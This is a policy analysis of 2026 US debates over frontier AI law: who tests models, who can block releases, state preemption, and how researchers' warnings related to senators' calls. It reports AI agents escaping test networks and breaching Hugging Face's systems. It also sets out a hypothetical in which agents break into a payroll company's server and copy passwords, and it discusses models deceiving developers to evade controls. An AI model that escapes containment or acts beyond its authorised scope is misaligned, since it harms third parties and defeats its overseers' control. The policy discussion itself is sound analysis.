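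Research on the European Union's privacy law gives the critics some support. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect. The supplier market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its rivals. Websites cut back on smaller suppliers in particular, perhaps because large ones seemed legally safer.

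But the privacy law applied to companies of almost every size, while most of the AI proposals would cover only a handful of frontier developers. The danger of regulatory capture is greater. Regulators would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies or hope to. Congress can reduce the danger with published rules, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and government funding for inspectors.

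Refusing to pass a law would not remove large companies' advantage either. The White House's review framework was still secret in September, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the large ones. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A public law would at least let small companies find out what the government expects. Zuckerberg was also an awkward defender of small competitors, since Meta is one of the largest companies the plan would have regulated.

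The argument that regulation would entrench the leading AI companies is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that it would bankrupt the industry. Light rules could do the first and very strict rules the second, but the same rule is unlikely to do both. Opponents need to specify which proposal they are criticizing.

### What Congress knows

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly on procedural grounds. He thought regulating something as "pervasive" as AI required hearing from people in the industry and debating how a regulator should work. He also warned that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the other kill switch bill, similarly called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".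 He wanted rules, but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

Paul was right about Kennedy's bill. Legislators have to decide what a kill switch must shut down, who may use it, and what happens to a hospital that depends on the model. They also have to consider whether a switch would work on an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. Passing the bill without a debate would have left all of this to the companies. The disagreements over the Cruz draft also suggest that regulating AI is harder than the Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman implied when he told Solender it was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the deficit.

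Congress is poorly equipped for technical questions. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995. Congress usually passes a general law and lets an expert agency fill in the details. That became riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still give an agency power to set technical standards, but it has to say so clearly. Lawsuits over a vague duty to be "reasonable" could therefore last years.

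The argument for waiting is less persuasive as a defence of Congress's record. Chuck Schumer brought lawmakers and technology executives together to plan AI legislation in 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been in committee for almost a year by September 2026. If members need to learn more, they can hold hearings on that bill, add technical staff and write a law that expires unless Congress renews it. Under Paul's standard, Congress should do more work before a vote, but it had not begun most of that work.

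### Public opinion

Polls offer the sceptics little support. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with competition with China, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

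Both polls were taken before the incidents of summer 2026 and before the argument became heated. The Gallup result is more relevant to Johnson's position because its question included slower development. The question did not include losing to China, which might have lowered support. A senator could not tell from either result whether to vote for a duty of care, mandatory audits or a pause, and people can favour rules in a poll without caring enough to change their vote.

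The law firm WilmerHale noted that many people called November's Democratic victory a "blue tidal wave" (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The result makes new rules more likely, but it is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI, because they had many other reasons to choose Democrats.

### The White House's position by December

In mid-September the White House was still undecided about supporting independent auditors because of worries about regulatory capture, according to 凤凰网. By the end of the month it had accepted the idea in voluntary form. On 29 September Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach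 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies agreed to a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls".

On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

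This was a real change from saying that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Having companies hire auditors to protect the public is also hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. But Trump had not accepted binding rules. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, said that in November the administration still wanted a light-touch approach and that any bill from the new Congress would have to survive a veto. Londono thought this could push Democrats towards modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Trump could also cite the accord as a reason to veto something stronger, especially if the companies meet their deadlines.

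The accord may still have some legal effect. WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertises an audit it never carried out could face a claim that it deceived customers, even though no law required the audit.

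## Who tests, who can block a release, and whether state laws survive

The senators, companies and campaigners who wanted a binding law despite Trump's opposition disagreed about who should test frontier models, who should be able to block a release, and whether state safety laws should stay in force. These questions are connected, because people will give up state laws more readily if the federal law is strict, and officials can make sensible decisions about blocking a model only if someone competent has tested it.

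### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Two texts from outside the Senate covered testing, the power to block releases, and the fate of state laws in some detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members of each party. Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI backed parts of the act in September.

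The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but a developer's duties also depend on its size. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would need ongoing outside assessments. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a dangerous model but had no revenue would apparently fall into neither group.

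The other text was a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Anthropic said in a statement that the draft represented the proposals in its June policy framework, which had asked for a government power to block dangerous models (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The company argued in June that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026).

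Safety advocates had therefore expected a tough bill, and many were angry when they read this one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic, which has a reputation for promoting safety, as now on the defensive.

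### Who should test

The cheapest arrangement is for companies to test their own models and the government to check the results. The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft was close to this, and would let the commerce secretary ask for proof and send auditors. Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, while inspectors can concentrate on doubtful cases. But an official who reads a company's results learns only about the dangers the company chose to look for. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

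The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September addressed the related problem of who writes the standards. An independent auditor is of limited use if the audited company wrote the standard, because a company with low standards can pass honestly. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the New York legislator Alex Bores, sponsor of the RAISE Act, wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards and audits to be mandatory and independent. The signatories did not say who should carry out the audits, so either private firms or government laboratories could meet their demand.

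Nobody yet knows how to define a safe frontier model, which is the best objection to government standards. Officials might adopt the tests that exist in 2027 and find them useless by 2028. That is a reason to let an agency revise the standards without a new act of Congress. But according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

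Private assessors can pay more than a federal agency and, unlike the developer, do not lose sales when a release is late. They can also catch what the developer missed, but only if they test differently. If the company's tests and the assessor's tests each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the assessor mostly reruns the company's tests, the figure will stay close to 20%. An assessor therefore needs enough access to design its own tests, as well as financial independence.

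The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on private assessors. The FRONTIER Act would require them to hold a federal licence, while Anthropic's draft would have them register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the developer could pay these assessors as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

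There is a case for letting assessors work without licences at first. Few people are qualified to assess frontier models, and a slow licensing office could leave companies with nobody to hire. An administration could also refuse a licence to an assessor whose findings it disliked.

But without licences, bad assessors may drive out good ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He made the same argument about Illinois's audit law in July. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the state lacks the capacity to run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies based elsewhere. A federal agency could set minimum requirements for audits and revoke the licences of auditors that ignore them.

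Licensing does not solve the whole problem, because the company still chooses and pays its assessor. Before 2008, American credit rating agencies had official recognition, but the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Anthropic's rule against paying for a particular result would not help much either, because an assessor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client.

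A better remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own assessors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Assessing AI is harder than measuring pollution, but a regulator could similarly assign assessors and pay them from fees charged to developers.

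Industry had the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime" and of the data developers would have to share. The regime might have been less aggressive than that suggests. Bullock pointed out that under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the government could punish a company for not hiring an auditor, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate.

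Hawley, Blumenthal and Cantwell wanted government experts to do more of the testing. Their case is strongest for weapons and weakest for loss of control. The main objection is that the government would need far more staff than it has. Secrecy is another problem, because S.2938 provides for classified tests whose results the public might never learn. The bill also requires the programme to arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible", though these would be classified too.

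*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, objected that although S.2938 gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate AI developers, it creates a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow. That is probably right, and the sponsors would not mind, since they asked for a plan for permanent oversight within a year.

The most sensible arrangement is for government laboratories to test for nuclear and biological weapons skills, and for licensed assessors to examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape. A Democratic aide on Cantwell's committee suggested something similar in October. Dividing the work would cost more than any single method, but Congress could charge the handful of very rich developers for it.

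### Who should be able to block a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint and S.2938, no one could block the release of a model that did badly in testing if its developer had cooperated. Supporters of this approach fear that a power to block releases could cause delays and be misused for political ends. OpenAI's plan relies instead on published findings to deter customers.

The government had already blocked a model without a law for the purpose. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He thought the decision might have been justified, but objected that officials had improvised it from powers designed for other things and had given the company no due process. Officials would still have those powers even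 if a new law gave them no power to block releases.

The FRONTIER Act would replace ad hoc action with a formal procedure. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The order could apply to development as well as deployment. Companies can usually challenge such orders in court under general administrative law. The Cruz draft would also let companies go to court, though the negotiators had not settled whether officials would need a judge's order before acting.

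An order that takes effect immediately is the fastest way to stop a dangerous model. But officials could also extract concessions by privately threatening to issue one, and a court cannot review an order that was never issued. After June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about this.

Anthropic's own draft would require the government to win in court first. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from not issuing an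 order.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role but conceded some details. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the burden of proof should not be so heavy that officials could never use that power in an emergency. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

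Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, but an AI catastrophe may be irreversible. He wanted officials to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that workplace safety law is faster than Anthropic's comparison implied, because a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days.

How much the delay matters depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose a court takes ten days to decide, and the model earns $50 million a day. Blocking it during the case costs $500 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a $100 billion disaster. Leaving it on the market for ten days has an expected cost of about $1 billion, so blocking first is worthwhile if officials are right more than half the time. For a $1 trillion disaster, they would have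 to be right only 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who fear extinction have little patience with court procedure. The calculation leaves out political abuse, which would make officials right less often and could do damage beyond the lost sales.

A temporary court order would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Officials could ask a judge for an immediate halt lasting a few days, and the company would then get a full hearing. The judge would have to weigh both the harm of acting too late and the harm of acting needlessly. If a judge was on call, this would take only hours longer than an order from the commerce secretary.

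Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's draft would leave the government with less power than it has now. Stanciuc reported that the draft would bar any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, and Hashim thought it arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop. Cimino wrote that it would not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls. If Cimino is right, the critics overstated the harm, but the draft would not protect Anthropic from another improvised order like the one in June. A clear law would need to specify which powers the government keeps.

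The thresholds, which Anthropic took from California law, were also disputed, and Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and surely cost far less than $1 billion. The department could still have argued that the same agents might cause much more harm, but it would have had to prove that the greater harm was imminent.

Cantwell's framework would require an audit before every release, so the government would not have to spot the danger in time. A security update or a safer version of an existing model might have to wait for an auditor, unless the rules exempted small changes. But only this approach would reliably stop a release when nobody in government had noticed a problem, though its reliability would depend on the quality of the audits.

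### Whether state laws should survive

The broadest form of preemption would replace all state AI laws with federal ones. Its supporters argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict law in California affects people in Ohio who never voted for it. This is a fair point about how a company builds a model, but it does not apply to every use of one. A state can forbid landlords from using a discriminatory screening tool without affecting other states. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws suggests that broad preemption has little chance.

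Milder wording can still override many state laws. The June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought this would reach beyond the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which some readers took to be the only laws affected. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock expected judges to treat state AI laws the same way and strike down any that companies could obey only by changing how they build models. That could include Texas rules against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, which few senators would want to defend overriding.

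The Cruz draft, OpenAI's blueprint, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all took roughly the same position, that federal law should override only state laws on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but states could still protect consumers and children. Bullock thought it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace each state audit and reporting rule with a stronger federal one. The federal government has more expertise than any state and can handle classified information.

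The best objection to a federal law that blocks further state action is that Congress may never update it. States enacted three frontier safety laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted none. If the federal law proves too weak, people have to wait for Congress to correct it. Anthropic's draft would make this worse, because the Commerce Department could not strengthen the standards either. Hashim found that indefensible given that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research group, said that a law replacing state rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

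Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June the company had said that state laws should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. By that standard, the leaked draft offered states too little in return for the powers they would lose. Four days after Politico published the draft, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

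Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He argued that the original already favoured the states where its wording was ambiguous, and that it preserved whistleblower laws and the right to sue under state common law. These are real protections, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Mowshowitz called the response an improvement but still unacceptable, because the federal standard that states would get in return was not very strong.

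The coalition behind the 16 September letter wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, as federal environmental laws often allow. A minimum would protect people in states with no AI law and let California or Illinois respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. S.2938 would have a similar effect because it has no preemption clause.

Companies object that a federal minimum would still let rules differ between states. Since they are unlikely to build a different frontier model for each state, the strictest state would effectively regulate the whole country. Complying with several state laws is inconvenient but manageable if they require similar reports, as the three existing laws do. It would be much harder if states required incompatible safeguards.

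The more serious obstacle is getting enough votes. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere. Democrats will probably have to offer Republicans some preemption of state laws to reach 60 votes in the Senate. They could delay the preemption until the federal tests were running, which would prevent a gap with no binding rules. They could also make it expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, to reduce the danger of being stuck with a weak law.

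| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Developers, with checks by Commerce | The government, though the need for a judge's order was unsettled | Overrides laws on certain risks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938 | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Leaves them in place |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | No release without a successful audit | No override by a weak federal standard |
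| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal department would monitor models | Pause on development, then federal charters | Unclear |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and private assessors | Nobody | Overrides laws on frontier risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Overrides risk disclosure, audit and incident laws |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Self-certified private evaluators | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Overrides similar laws and state powers to suspend models, with changes promised |
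| Coalition letter | Independent auditors, using government standards | Not specified | Federal minimum that states may exceed |

### Example: a model breaks into another company

Suppose one of the largest developers is testing an unreleased model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. On Monday its staff find that agents left the test network over the weekend and entered a payroll company's server, where they copied passwords and read customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is about $5 million. The developer still plans to release the model in two months.

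State law might not require a report about agents that simply found an open connection. California's SB 53 covers loss of control of a model when it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in certain circumstances and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A federal law that copied California's definition would have the same gap.

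The rules OpenAI requested in September would require the developer to notify the payroll company promptly and in writing, because the agents had reached confidential information. None of the other proposals clearly includes this duty, although the payroll company needs to change its passwords. OpenAI also wanted other serious incidents reported to the federal government but had not defined which incidents would count. CAISI would evaluate the model before release and publish its findings, but the developer could release the model regardless of the findings.

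S.2938 would not require the developer to tell anyone about the break-in. The agents' conduct would fit the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", but that definition guides the Energy Department's tests and does not trigger a report. If officials learned of it some other way, they could demand the model's weights and training details, and the developer would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. They could recommend better containment, but they could not stop the release of a model whose developer had cooperated.

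Under the Cruz draft, the commerce secretary could ask the developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions and could send auditors to test the model. One local radio report also described a duty to assess and report serious risks. Rozen does not say whether a break-in with no deaths would count as a catastrophic risk, or how soon the Commerce Department would learn of it. If officials decided the model was unsafe, they could try to block its release, though they might have to persuade a judge first.

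Cantwell's framework fits the case better, because its standards would cover agents that escape from secure tests. The developer would have to report the incident, but the framework sets no deadline. The release would then depend on an audit, and an auditor who thought the agents might escape again could withhold approval. The developer would then have to fix the problem or, if the final rules allowed it, find a more lenient auditor.

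The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would probably lead to different results, even though both refer to imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor would examine whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The commerce secretary could immediately suspend work on the model if they concluded that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner describes a duty to report accidents to CAISI, but it is unclear whether this break-in would be serious enough to require a report.

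Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on containment failures, and the developer might have to report this failure directly. Stopping the release would be hard, because Commerce would have to convince a judge that a model which had done $5 million of damage was about to do more than $1 billion, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Two months before the release, the developer could argue that the harm was not imminent. If the department waited until the week of the release, it would have very little time to win its case.

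The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would already have stopped the developer from training the model. After the pause, the new department would monitor development and could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how quickly a company would have to report a break-in.

The developer might instead keep the model for its own researchers, as OpenAI intended with the prototype behind much of the Hugging Face breach. Cantwell's pre-release audit would then never happen, and the Cruz draft's power to block releases would not apply. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could still apply, because it covers development, and Anthropic's draft would let a court restrict a model's use. OpenAI's blueprint would have assessors examine powerful internal models periodically, but they could only recommend changes. In its letter, the coalition asked for models to be examined before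 they are deployed "both internally and externally". An audit before internal use would cover such a model, provided the law defined when testing ends and use begins.

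## How the warnings, the senators' calls and OpenAI's request were connected

Within two days of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI had asked Congress for a law and several senators had sent letters or promised legislation. That order of events makes it look as if the researchers' warnings caused the rest, but much of the activity had started earlier in 2026:

- 2 June: Trump signed his order on voluntary government review of AI models, and OpenAI issued its blueprint for a federal safety law.
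- 3 June: Sam Altman promoted the blueprint on Capitol Hill, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.
- 10 June: Anthropic published a competing framework.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Mark Warner was due to give a Senate speech that day warning that AI's effects "could be catastrophic", Duball reported. He had a bill to require pre-release testing.
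- 23 July: House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.
- 29 July: Altman met Ted Cruz.
- 30 July: Amy Klobuchar said that she and John Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*.
- 4 August: The White House met AI companies to discuss its voluntary testing framework, while Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance, as Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reported.
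- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach.
- 3 September: Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra.
- 8 September: Coxon resigned, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him.
- 9 September: OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the breach, Sanders wrote to every senator, and Maria Cantwell criticised the Senate talks.
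- 12 September: Dario Amodei called for slower AI development.
- 14 September: The Senate returned from recess, and Trump called the danger a hoax.
- 16 September: Sanders held his briefing. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill.
- 23 September: Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.
- 24 September: Four senators announced a disclosure bill.
- 29 September: Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled. AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

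### What the senators cited

Some senators pointed to the researchers, but others pointed to the summer's incidents or to no particular event.

| Senator | Call | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Letter to all senators, 9 September | Coxon's post |
| Kelly | Appeal to Washington to wake up, September | The researchers' warnings |
| Hawley | Investigation of OpenAI, 9 September | New evidence on the Hugging Face breach, with a mention of the researchers |
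| Blumenthal | Letter to Altman, 9 September | New evidence about OpenAI's agents, and limits on outside audits |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Request for a vote on S.2938, mid-September | Recent incidents |
| Sanders | Bill announced on 3 September | The incidents and the companies' own promises |
| Warner | Speech and bill, July | AI's effects on the country in general |
| Cruz | Post on X, by 10 September | Biological or nuclear threats |
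| Klobuchar | Statements, 10 and 11 September | "The greatest risks posed by AI models" |
| Cantwell | Post on X, by 11 September | Cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons |

Hawley's letter is the most informative case because it mentions both the breach and the warnings. The evidence he cited came from OpenAI's August report. His staff probably started on the 16 questions and the document request before Coxon resigned, though they could have written them in the day after. But Hawley can only have added the passage about Anthropic researchers' estimates of extinction after Hubinger gave his figure on 8 September. Most likely, Hawley was already planning to investigate and used the warnings to strengthen his case. They may also have led him to send the letter a few days sooner.

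Sanders cited Coxon more directly than any other senator, but he had announced his bill five days before Coxon's post. Gold also linked his briefing to the recent security incidents. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill, introduced in the House in July, cited the Hugging Face hack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. After Coxon resigned, Lieu repeated that federal law needed such a switch. Sanders and Lieu each already had a proposal, and the warnings gave them a reason to bring it up again.

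Klobuchar did not mention Coxon in her published remarks, but he may have prompted her to say "we need to act now and not wait." She gave one statement to Semafor for an article that opened with his warning. Cruz also posted about his bill when the warnings were in the news.

Cantwell's proposals changed between September and October. Rozen reported that in September she wanted scientists at the national laboratories to find out whether models "could enable sophisticated cyberattacks" or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. She did not mention loss of control, the researchers' main worry, but her October framework covered it, along with agents that escape from tests. The researchers may have influenced her, though the summer's escapes could explain the change equally well. The September omission may also mean little, because a post on X is too short to list all of a senator's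 concerns.

### Whether Coxon's resignation motivated the Cruz draft

LaCasse, writing for a trade association of privacy professionals, reported that Coxon's resignation had "motivated largely" the bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. He attributed this to sources who had spoken to Semafor. But Gold did not report this in her Semafor article. She wrote that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and she described the bill as already "in-the-works". Her sources thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, which LaCasse changed to before the midterms. His account looks like a loose paraphrase rather than independent evidence.

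It also conflicts with the dates. Klobuchar promised the bill 40 days before Coxon resigned. Cruz had confirmed in the summer that the markup of a frontier model framework would wait until after the recess, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*. Senators were still negotiating over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and requirements to reduce risks, and they still disagreed on these in September. The Senate Commerce Committee's agenda for 5 August, in *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026), listed five bills, on subjects such as chatbots and AI toys, but no frontier model bill.

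The senators may have been close to a deal in July, before Anthropic's objections held it up. The date is uncertain because Newsquawk's undated summary of the Punchbowl report ran beside headlines from late October and could describe a later stage of the talks. Klobuchar's remark is firmer evidence that the bill was well advanced before the warnings.

Her remark also makes it harder to argue that Coxon sped up the bill. On 10 September, Gold reported that the senators might introduce it the following week, the Senate's first week back. That was the timing Klobuchar had promised in July. The warnings may have kept the senators to their timetable, but there is no sign that the warnings brought the date forward. The senators did not introduce the bill that week.

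This bill grew out of one that Thune and Klobuchar had worked on in the previous Congress, so the summer's incidents did not start it either. The incidents probably made it more urgent, since Klobuchar made her promise at a hearing partly about AI cyber threats, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach.

### How the press described the cause

On 10 September, Business Standard ran a short Reuters item headlined "US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings". The text mentions no Anthropic researcher and only one senator, Hawley. It reports his investigation of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's request to Congress. It attributes the growing scrutiny to "high-profile incidents" of AI agents escaping controls, whereas the headline suggests that the researchers' warnings prompted the senators' calls.

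The headline may have been written for a longer text, which could explain the mismatch. Geo News carried a fuller version of the Reuters story that did describe the warnings. "After" also doesn't have to mean "because of", though many readers will take it that way.

Reuters changed its emphasis within days. On 11 September, Rozen attributed the pressure on Congress to reports of agents hacking outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. In her next story on the same negotiations, which the Michigan radio station WHTC republished, she wrote that alarm had grown the previous week after Coxon resigned, and she did not mention the hacking. Both accounts are true, but a reader of the second would credit Coxon with more of the pressure. The resignation came with a frightening quotation and is easier to explain in one sentence than the breach, which OpenAI took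 five weeks to describe in full.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

Lehane based OpenAI's request on Astra's abilities, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and the essay in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, urged "extreme caution" about rapid progress and possible recursive self-improvement. Lehane did not mention Coxon, Hubinger or anyone else from Anthropic.

In his essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, publicly raised concerns about the same process that worried Coxon. Coxon had said that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, but Pachocki evidently took them seriously. OpenAI could therefore have reached its position without help from Anthropic's researchers.

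Lehane's silence about Coxon proves little on its own. He did not name Hugging Face either, although he asked for a rule that closely fits what OpenAI's agents did there. OpenAI also had an obvious reason not to cite a former employee who had just accused it of gambling with people's lives.

OpenAI's earlier conduct is better evidence. The company had published its blueprint three months before, and Altman took it to Congress the next day. On his way into the office of House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, he told Semafor he thought policymakers could reconcile OpenAI's plan with Trump's new order. Semafor wrote that the AI companies were probably too late to get a bill passed that year.

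Part of OpenAI's September request, that governments should help decide when development slows or stops, also followed earlier discussions. In late July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the open letter on slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had also talked to the White House about building tools to "pace" AI. He wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control them. He was already showing officials what Astra could do, though OpenAI did not release it until September.

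Lehane published his post the day after Coxon's thread. According to LaCasse, who cites Punchbowl, OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". OpenAI may have hurried to respond while lawmakers were paying attention, but it also had other reasons to choose that week. It had released Astra six days earlier, the Senate was about to return, and the four California bills that Lehane endorsed were awaiting the governor's decision. Lehane also referred to a plan for reporting misalignment incidents that OpenAI had announced the week before, so at least some of the material was older than Coxon's thread.

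Coxon and OpenAI may also have been responding to the same developments. Hubinger said recursive self-improvement was approaching faster than Anthropic had expected, and Lehane cited AI's growing role in research. If this progress was alarming people at both companies, the warning and the request could have come in the same week without one causing the other.

### Whether OpenAI and the senators acted together

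OpenAI had contact with at least one of the senators writing the main bill. A photograph that Lau and colleagues published shows Altman leaving a meeting with Cruz on 29 July, the day before Klobuchar announced that a bill was coming. By 10 September, AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft. Gold and Wu reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks.

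This is typical of lobbying, and it doesn't show that OpenAI and the senators planned their September statements together. Nobody has reported what Altman and Cruz discussed, or that Klobuchar, who made the July announcement, attended the meeting.

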